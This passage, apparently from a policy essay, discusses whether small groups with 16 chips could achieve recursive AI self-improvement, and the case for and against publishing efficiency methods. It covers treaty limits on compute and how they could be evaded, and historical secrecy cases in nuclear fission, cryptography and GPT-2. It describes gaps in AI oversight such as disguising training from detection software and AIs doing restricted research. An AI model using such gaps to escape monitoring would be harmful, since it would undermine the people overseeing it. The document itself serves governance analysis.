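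Training could also become a bottleneck. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which the available training compute caps the gains from better algorithms. In that case, progress on a fixed number of chips would eventually stop, however good the research. But the paper also suggests that so much past progress may have depended on scale because researchers expected to have large clusters and looked for methods that suited them. A group limited to 16 chips would have good reason to look for methods that suit small clusters.

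### Sixteen chips with unlimited agents

Suppose a small group can rent as many agents as it likes and use its own chips only for experiments. The table shows how many experiments 16 H100s could complete in 90 days, ignoring setup time.

| Size of each experiment | Experiments in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Five minutes on one chip, as in autoresearch | 415,000 |
| A full NanoGPT speedrun at 77.5 seconds on eight chips | 200,000 |
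| Training nanochat to GPT-2's level, at 1.65 hours on eight chips | 2,600 |
| A training run of 10²² FLOP | 5 |
| A training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP | 1 |

At the top of the table, the group has nearly 600 times as many experiments as Karpathy's agent used. Thinking of enough good ideas would probably be the harder part, so better agents would help a lot. At the bottom, thousands of agents would have to wait for the same few results. They could study those results more carefully, but they couldn't try many alternatives.

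The agents' usefulness therefore depends on the kind of method the group is looking for. An optimiser that works equally well at every scale could turn up in the first few rows. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP to reach human level, so the group could run only two full attempts per quarter. It would have to recognise the right design from much smaller tests, which may not show the design's advantage.

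Using the agents' research to produce better agents would be harder still, because a better training method doesn't improve the agents the group rents. The group would have to train its own model that does research at least as well as the rented ones. As a rough guide, training Grok 4 used about 2,500 times as much compute as 16 chips supply in a year, so training efficiency would have to double more than eleven times before the group could train an equivalent from scratch in that time.

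Until then, the group's workforce wouldn't grow as its methods improved. If the group worked alone with a fixed number of agents at r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.78 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.89 times. Progress made outside the group, in published methods and stronger rented models, would shorten the wait.

The group could take a shortcut by downloading an open-weight model that is already a capable researcher, then improving its harness or training it a little further. AIDE² shows that changes to a harness can make an agent more productive without any training, but not that such gains keep building on one another.

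Large companies would have the same agents and far more chips. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. Even if the small group rented that many agents, it would have only 16 chips to test their ideas on. A small group is more likely to make the important discovery first if it requires an unusual idea that the large companies aren't looking for.

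### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before any of the agent projects above. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

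Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Compute came up as a possible obstacle in 11 interviews and data in five. Some people who mentioned compute saw an engineering problem that more investment could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. This is a particular problem for the 16-chip group, which can't make up for poor judgement by running more large experiments.

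People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen AI improve quickly and earlier objections turn out wrong, but also that strong believers often leave academia to join the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

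We can't infer from this sample how common these views are among AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and only about one in seven took part. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and an AI model sorted some of the answers.

Forecasts from around the same time were more cautious about speed. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was much more confident in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system that could build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028.

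Field's team also asked whether companies would sell access to models that can greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The most common reason for keeping them private, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling access would help competitors. In ten interviews, people said companies would rather use their limited chips for their own research. One person estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of researchers who would cost $1 million. If companies keep their best research models private, a group with 16 chips will have to rely on weaker commercial models or open-weight models.

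## Arguments for and against publishing efficiency methods

A group with 16 chips depends heavily on what other people publish. It can copy a published training recipe for free, even if developing it cost a company millions of dollars in experiments. A laboratory that finds an efficiency method, a technique that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, must therefore decide whether to publish it. People who disagree about that decision mostly disagree about how soon others would find the method anyway, and about what anyone could do with the time gained by withholding it.

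### The case for withholding

A company can shut down its chatbot, but once it publishes a method for training one cheaply, it can't take the method back, even if the method later turns out to be dangerous. If it waits, it can still publish next year.

Publication also helps the developers who take the fewest precautions. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats this as a central long-term risk of open research. When developers all have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them reach the frontier together. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six months of safety work once it is otherwise ready. A developer with a one-year lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by a less careful competitor. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower.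 Bostrom expects that a large enough pool of competitors would include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Efficiency methods also weaken government controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that chips are a good target for regulation because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and officials can count them or block their sale. Algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to restrict. If a published method cuts the compute needed for some capability tenfold, a rule that limits a group to 16 chips allows it to do what would previously have taken 160.

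Several groups may each have to decide whether to publish the same method. Suppose the method is dangerous, and each group has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 5% for one group, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. They suggested that each group should give weight to the others' views as well as its own. The curse also makes any one group's silence less valuable, because a method known to fifty groups will probably get out anyway.

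The publications that matter most may not look dangerous. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and post the results on arXiv and GitHub. Many of them say their work makes AI more controllable or robust, and he thinks most of them are sincere. Campaigns against large language models may help these researchers, who can say that they don't like language models either. Byrnes doesn't propose banning their work. He calls regulating it "a hell of an ask" and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. Voluntary withholding would also be difficult, because a researcher whose toy model will matter in ten years has little reason to think it special.

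### What a delay is worth

Suppose 10,000 groups could use a method to build something dangerous, each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any given month, and adequate defences will be ready in 24 months. Together the groups create a risk of about 1% a month. If a laboratory publishes the method today, the risk lasts 24 months, but if it withholds it and somebody else publishes the same method after six months, the risk lasts 18 months.

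| Time until somebody else publishes | Total risk if the laboratory publishes now | Total risk if it stays silent | Risk added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21.4% | 20.6% | 0.8 points |
| 6 months | 21.4% | 16.5% | 4.9 points |
| 12 months | 21.4% | 11.4% | 10.1 points |
| 24 months or more | 21.4% | 0% | 21.4 points |

The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how strongly the harm depends on the time until independent discovery. The same method, with the same potential for misuse, adds 27 times as much risk in the last row as in the first. A delay is also worth much less if nobody uses it to prepare, because the same catastrophe may then just happen later.

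Secrecy can also slow the defences, since people can't prepare for a method they don't know about. Suppose secrecy delays the defences by eight months but the method's spread by only six. The risk then lasts for 26 months and comes to 23.0%, which is higher than if the laboratory had published. In this model, secrecy helps only if it delays the method's spread by more than it delays the defences.

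Withholding a method also gains only limited time, because even if nobody rediscovered it, other improvements would eventually make up for its absence. For a method that cuts compute tenfold, this would take about 25 months if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, 12 months at 10-fold and 7 months at 60-fold. It would take three times as long for the thousandfold saving that Byrnes expects from a brain-like method. Withholding an ordinary improvement therefore gains little time, though withholding a new kind of method could gain a lot.

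However, those yearly rates come from a field where researchers publish a lot. If many laboratories kept their methods secret, the public rate would fall and each method would stay secret longer. A laboratory that considers only the effect of its own next paper may therefore conclude that publishing is harmless, even when all such papers together make a large difference.

### Rediscovery and defence

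The most common objection to withholding is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, accept this as a reason to be sceptical of withholding, but point out that a delay can still matter if it gives people time to build defences. In computer security, for example, researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker first and publish once a fix is available.

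A software maker can fix a flaw, but nobody can make training expensive again once an efficiency method is public. Defenders could use a delay in publication only to protect whatever people might attack with cheaper AI, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that disclosure is more likely to help defenders when a fix exists and can spread quickly, as it often can in software. Misuse of AI may exploit people and institutions, which nobody can change quickly.

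A method that makes all AI cheaper helps both attackers and defenders, and the balance will differ from one field to another. Network defenders could use cheaper AI to search their own code, but people defending against disease would still need to test and manufacture any vaccines it designed.

Pilz, Heim and Brown are more reassuring because they expect the largest developers to reach a new dangerous capability first, which would let them warn others before it spreads. But a warning helps only if the leading developer tests for the danger and reports what it finds early enough for governments to respond. Publishing an efficiency method gives them less time. The argument also fails if a small group discovers the capability first while the large companies are working on something else.

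### Who gains from secrecy

Withholding methods leaves more power with whoever already has them. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that a few wealthy research groups and countries could end up controlling AI, and that a laboratory could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for helping to found OpenAI. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, he said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

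Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. But if there is a hardware overhang, and the last discovery needed to build a system works on hardware that small groups already have, openness can also make it more likely that one of those groups ends up in control. Suppose a company is ten times as likely as a small group to make any particular discovery, and a system needs three. If each project has to make all three itself, the company is a thousand times as likely to succeed. If two are public, the company is only ten times as likely to make the last one, and a hundred small groups together would have better odds than the company.

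Some people hope that many AI systems with different owners would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this would solve the safety problem. Systems built from the same published code might share a flaw, and AIs that kept one another in check would not necessarily act in people's interests.

### Outside checks

Bostrom also sees a safety benefit in openness. Developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they soon find out if it doesn't work. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may care more about the public good than a company's own staff do.

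Publishing methods lets other researchers find mistakes. Besiroglu's team could correct Hoffmann's scaling law because Hoffmann's paper included a chart of its results. ARC Prize could show that the two-speed design of Sapient's puzzle-solving network contributed little, because Sapient had released the code. If companies announced efficiency gains without details, governments would have trouble telling whether a small cluster could really be used to build dangerous AI.

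A laboratory can meet part of this objection by publishing its safety work and keeping its efficiency methods secret. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Evaluators don't need to know how a developer saved compute in training to test whether its chatbot will help somebody make a weapon.

Safety research is harder to separate from capabilities research for a new kind of AI, because researchers need to know how a system learns before they can study how to make it safe. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes accepts that keeping a brain-like method secret would prevent public assessment of the risks and allow little outside research on safety. But he says that if word of the method got out, events would move too fast for anyone to respond. The only deliberate slowdown he can imagine requires excellent secrecy and one group far ahead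 of the rest, which then gives up its lead to test carefully. He thinks this would gain months at best.

### Building AI early to shrink the overhang

If an overhang builds up because chips accumulate while ideas are missing, then finding and spreading the ideas sooner should make it smaller. Some people worried about AI used this reasoning to argue for developing AI as fast as possible. They argued that as long as the smartest AI needs a large share of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of copies that think far faster than people, so change would be gradual and society would have time to adapt. If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes this argument and rejects it. According to the website, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the argument in 2023 as a reason for his company to move quickly.

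Yudkowsky and Soares reply that using all the hardware doesn't prevent a sudden jump. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and the same resources could then run a thousand AIs, each faster than the original. They expect large efficiency gains to be possible because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. They see the real problem as making an AI that reliably cares about what its designers want, and they doubt that a rapid series of ever smarter AIs would teach anyone how to do that.

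They add that Altman went on to build much more computing hardware, and conclude that the argument was an excuse. His motives don't show whether the argument is right, but the new hardware is relevant to it. Companies spend the money they earn from early AI products on more chips. Those chips may be running language models today, but their owners could switch them to a more efficient method as soon as they had the code. Building AI early can therefore leave a larger overhang for the next discovery.

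The argument for publishing is stronger if chip production stays fixed and progress comes in many small steps. Each improvement would then be released when there is less hardware to run it on than there would be later, and people would gain experience with weaker systems first. If a very different method arrives suddenly, years of experience with language models may not help much.

### What researchers wanted to share in 2019

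*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly, 39% somewhat). In the question, this meant a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethical implications of publishing, so someone could support review without wanting to withhold anything. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it higher priority.

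In the same survey, 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. Most also thought that researchers should almost always share detailed descriptions of their methods, while they should be encouraged to share code and training data. The answers of academics and people in industry did not differ significantly.

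Efficiency methods are harder to withhold than trained models. A laboratory can keep a trained model, which is a large file, on its own server, but a competent reader may need only a few pages to copy a better optimiser. A laboratory that followed the respondents' preferences could therefore keep its model private and still publish the method that made it cheap to train.

The answers predate ChatGPT and the agents that now do AI research, so we can't infer from them what researchers think today. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and their work had fewer citations. Industry researchers who build products may rarely publish at these conferences, and the survey would have missed them.

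### Between full release and silence

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the choice into what to release, when and to whom. For an efficiency method, this leads to several intermediate options.

| Option | What a small group receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The whole method, some months later | Somebody has to use the time |
| Results without the method | Proof that a large saving is possible | Rivals learn what to look for |
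| Sharing with selected parties | Nothing, unless it leaks | Somebody has to choose the recipients |
| Review before publication | Whatever the reviewers allow | Reviewers may not recognise a dangerous method |

Publishing a result without the method can give away much of what the laboratory wanted to protect. In the earlier calculation, if an announcement encourages so many rivals to look for the method that they find it after six months instead of twelve, the benefit of withholding the details falls from 10.1 percentage points to 4.9. Laboratories also struggle to keep the details secret because staff take ideas with them when they change jobs.

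A laboratory that doesn't publish a method can still get some outside scrutiny by showing it to a government institute, to safety researchers or to competitors who promise to follow the same rules. But if the laboratory chooses its own reviewers, outsiders have little reason to trust the result. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore want established institutions to oversee such decisions, as specialist bodies in biology do when they classify microorganisms by risk. They also suggest assessing projects before they start, as ethics boards do in medicine. This is difficult in AI because much of the research aims at methods that work for almost anything.

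Reviewers of an efficiency method could at least ask for measurements such as how much compute it saves and whether the saving grows with scale. A method that helps only above 10²⁵ FLOP does little for a group with 16 chips. But small experiments often can't show how the saving changes at larger scales.

Bostrom suggests that a project could be open at first and closed later. Early results would probably have spread by the time anyone built advanced AI, so publishing them has little downside. But if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. The laboratory also has to recognise when to stop.

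Laboratories have private reasons both to publish methods and to withhold them. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a secretive employer may struggle to hire the best. But companies also keep methods secret to stay ahead of competitors, which slows small groups down whether or not a method is dangerous. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that even in an open field, few researchers release everything needed to run or easily reproduce their work. A review process would add safety to the existing reasons for withholding.

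### MIRI's draft treaty

A laboratory's own policy doesn't bind its competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would bind them too. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would both have exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

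Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside monitored facilities. The largest unmonitored cluster would therefore be the same size as the small cluster in the earlier sections. Its owner could secretly break the lower limit within 18 days but would need five years to break the upper one.

If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, the limit on cluster size has to fall at the same rate to remain equally safe. The table shows how long it would take for the limit to reach a single chip.

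| Yearly fall in required compute | Limit falls to one H100 | Limit falls to one RTX 4090 gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 60× | 8 months | 16 months |

Scher and colleagues use the 3-fold rate and also conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Their proposed treaty would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, because by one estimate the transformer alone reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

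Finally, they expect that alternatives to deep learning would probably need far less compute, and they concede that the treaty would not be robust if one succeeded. The permitted cluster could train Byrnes's imagined brain-like system in about five weeks. The limits on chips and training would do very little against such an alternative, and almost everything would depend on the research restrictions.

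### Whether anyone could enforce it

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, for example those on a published list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

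These checks would work best against a large company, which needs many skilled employees and a big training run, and much less well against a few people testing toy models on their own chips. A cap of 16 H100s would not stop much of this research, since about half of the methods in Barnett's 2025 study would have been possible with only 8. Someone working alone also has no colleagues who might report the work.

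In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, describes other ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes, so even an honest state could struggle to prove it had no secret project. If AI systems learned to do the research, rules aimed at human researchers would lose much of their effect. The small number of experts helps enforcement, because a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention.

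Checking hardware is easier in principle, but much of the technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control chips and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Meters built into chips to count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling 3-fold a year, it would fall 400- to 6,600-fold in that time. Software can already recognise AI training in a data centre with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, so their plan doesn't have to wait for the meters.

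Under the draft, countries could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually by disrupting a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for any of this does not yet exist, so they also describe a gradual approach that starts with countries sharing information.

*The Closing Window* examines how governments could keep the option of a treaty open. Barnett rates each development that would make a treaty harder by how easily governments could reverse it. He considers tampering with chip monitors reversible, the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and further algorithmic progress and new kinds of AI almost impossible to reverse. He recommends acting early because he expects no clear warning before it is too late.

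For now, he recommends that governments track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and require companies to report what their systems can do. They would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent through the cloud. He does not recommend a ban on research. A university could still use 16 chips, but it would depend on a company that can identify its customers and cut them off. The policy would not affect clusters that small groups already own.

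### What would count as a banned result

Scher and colleagues want to restrict only research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would explicitly allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. But the same methods often serve both purposes. FlashAttention speeds up almost any transformer, including one that interprets a car's cameras. The optimiser Muon, which came from a contest with tiny models, would be just as hard to classify.

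A regulator could instead define a banned result by its effect, for example any method that reduces the compute needed for a fixed loss by more than 10%. But nobody can measure the saving until someone has done the research. Small tests would miss methods that help only at large scale, and a change in loss may not capture an improvement in reasoning. The rule would also have to cover better training text, which accounts for much of the recent progress, so it might ban ordinary work such as a librarian removing errors from a public collection.

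A list of approved methods avoids some of these problems, because inspectors only have to notice that a method is new. It suits large training runs, where the developer has to ask for permission anyway. If it applied to all research, it would forbid people from trying anything a committee had not already approved.

### The costs to science and free speech

A broad ban would seriously harm universities, which use efficiency methods to study models they could not otherwise afford. Cheaper training also helps doctors, engineers and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from chip controls, partly to protect privacy. If dangerous AI could run on small machines, governments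 would have to either end that exemption or lose the protection the controls were meant to provide.

Restrictions on publishing would also meet legal resistance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers computer source code. That doesn't rule out every restriction, and Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already limits the publication of nuclear research. But someone who reads about a nuclear weapon still needs uranium or plutonium to build one. If an efficient AI method existed, its readers might already own everything else they needed to use it. Disclosure would then be more dangerous than it is for most nuclear research, and a ban would affect far more people.

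Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison persuades only those who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction enough to justify the treaty. Somebody who thinks the chance is far lower would expect the treaty to restrict science for decades while providing very little protection.

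## What happened when results were withheld or published

Historians have studied two cases of secrecy outside AI: nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, and the cryptography that now protects online payments. They have looked at how long the secrets lasted and what happened in the meantime. AI companies have kept methods secret too, but more recently and often for commercial reasons, so their cases are harder to judge.

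### Szilard's campaign over fission

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom hit by one neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) released two, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would grow very quickly. He patented the idea in 1934. The British patent office kept the patent unpublished until 1949 at Szilard's request, according to Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy.

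Historians disagree about what the patent was for. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats it as an attempt to control how others used the idea. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein argues that Szilard wanted the British authorities to notice the idea and pay for experiments. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Grace, doesn't settle the question but concludes that the patent achieved neither aim. The fifteen years of secrecy protected very little at first, because in 1934 nobody knew of an atom that behaved this way. Szilard wanted to start his search with iridium, which is 15 places from uranium in the periodic table.

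At the start of 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep Nazi Germany from learning of any evidence that fission releases more neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

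In February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that he might soon send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but asked the journal to hold them.

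At the end of March, Szilard and his friends proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who made each discovery first but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington supported the plan, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts.

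Joliot refused. Weart's account gives several reasons:

- He believed in open science.
- He expected somebody else to publish first if he waited.
- He needed credit for discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power.
- His group had read a mistaken press report that Americans had already published the main result.
- The request came from two refugees with little standing. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him.

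The Columbia group gave up and let the journal print its papers after a delay of about three weeks. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research on nuclear energy.

Joliot's refusal alone was enough to end the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But Fermi and Bohr, like Joliot, thought a bomb was unlikely, and their doubts were reasonable given what physicists knew in early 1939.

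### The graphite measurements

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded other physicists to withhold papers. The US government's uranium committee left censorship to the scientists. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged for journals to send him papers on fission for a committee of physicists to review. Within weeks, the committee controlled everything Americans published on the subject. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit.

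The committee started too late to stop a paper from Berkeley on neptunium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs a neutron. Neptunium decays into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Szilard had just persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted this, but the Berkeley researchers hadn't connected their work to fission. In July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in a secret report that a reactor could make a new explosive in a similar way.

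Historians have argued most about the graphite measurements. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Physicists express how readily an atom absorbs neutrons as the area of an imaginary target, measured in millibarns.

| Source | Neutron absorption by pure carbon |
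|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction in Germany, 1939 | 3.0 millibarns |
| Herbert Anderson and Fermi at Columbia, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Germany, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| American repeat, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value | 3.2 |

Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the Columbia result, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. Weart thinks this secrecy could conceivably have changed the course of the war. After their own measurement, the Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

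Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, disagree. They translated German wartime reports, simulated Bothe's experiment, and found that his graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million. Boron absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so this was enough to more than double the absorption. Bothe overestimated how much pure carbon absorbs, but he was right that the graphite he could get was impractical. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months. The German army took it into account in a February 1942 review, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

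The Americans succeeded because they had better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42, they learned that a company in Pennsylvania was making graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. They used the highest wartime priority to order 250 tons of purified graphite, and Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction in December 1942. In Germany, even the steel industry was short of coke.

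On this account, publishing the Columbia figure would have told the Germans little. Heisenberg had already predicted the same number, and Park and colleagues think Fermi got it partly through errors in his experiment. A published measurement might have made the Germans suspect boron a few months earlier, but it wouldn't have given them low-boron coke. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied slightly purer graphite in 1940, but Park's team thinks he may have meant graphite heated to a higher temperature, which would not have removed the boron.

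Secrecy also hindered the Germans. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never saw Hanle's result. With it and a better figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, he could have calculated an absorption of 5.0 millibarns, almost the same as the American value from 1942.

MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein puts more weight on the institutions the campaign created. Voluntary censorship gradually became military secrecy, which lasted for decades even though the people who set it up had expected it to be temporary. Vannevar Bush, who led America's wartime research, warned in 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

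### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography is a closer parallel to an efficiency method, because anyone with a computer can use a new technique as soon as they know it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Banks and governments sent keys around the world by courier, which was expensive and gave the couriers a chance to sell them.

James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that the receiver could do the work instead. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the idea to Bob giving out open padlocks. Anyone can lock a box with one, but only Bob has the key. Singh dates the idea to 1969, while NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* says Ellis proposed it as early as 1970. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, gives 1960, which is probably a mistake,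 since by Singh's account Ellis only joined GCHQ's cryptographic division in 1965.

Ellis couldn't find the mathematics to make his idea work. Two younger colleagues did: Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson in 1974. The arithmetic behind Williamson's method is short enough to show with small numbers:

1. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Alice secretly picks 6. She divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
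3. Bob secretly picks 15. He divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
4. Alice divides 19⁶ by 23 and Bob divides 8¹⁵ by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared key.

An eavesdropper sees only 23, 5, 8 and 19. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret ones on an ordinary computer.

GCHQ classified all of this. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea and a method very similar to Williamson's. In 1977 three researchers at MIT published the equivalent of Cocks's method, now called RSA. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes how the agencies watched this happen. In July 1976, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work, but a month later they had a method. In October an official at the NSA, GCHQ's American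 counterpart, concluded in a memo that the secret was out.

GCHQ kept its own role secret for another 21 years. According to Singh, it was about to announce the discovery in 1987, but a retired intelligence officer's embarrassing memoir, *Spycatcher*, made it cautious again. It announced the discovery in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

Some details are still disputed. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* qualifies its description of GCHQ's papers with "if authentic and complete", though Schneier reports that experts accept the claim. *Of riddles wrapped in Enigmas*, a Times Higher Education review evidently by Diffie, says that Singh's book on cryptography wrongly dates one of Diffie's 1976 talks to 1974.

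A more important disagreement is whether GCHQ understood its discovery. Singh writes that Ellis was trying to solve the problem of distributing keys. Schneier argues that GCHQ never saw the discovery as a solution to that problem. Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to send secret messages to strangers, so the agency had little use for the method and didn't think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Businesses and private individuals needed both, so if Schneier is right, secrecy kept the method from the people who would find it most useful.

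Publishing cryptography research caused less harm than the agencies feared. In 1979 an NSA mathematician warned that wider knowledge of cryptography would erode the agency's technical advantage. Bomgardner, who writes for the NSA's own history centre, says the agency kept doing its job successfully. Public-key cryptography also made secure online shopping possible.

### GPT-2 and its replications

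OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and released only the smallest of four versions. It withheld the larger models, the training text and the training code, citing the risk of malicious uses such as spam and fake news.

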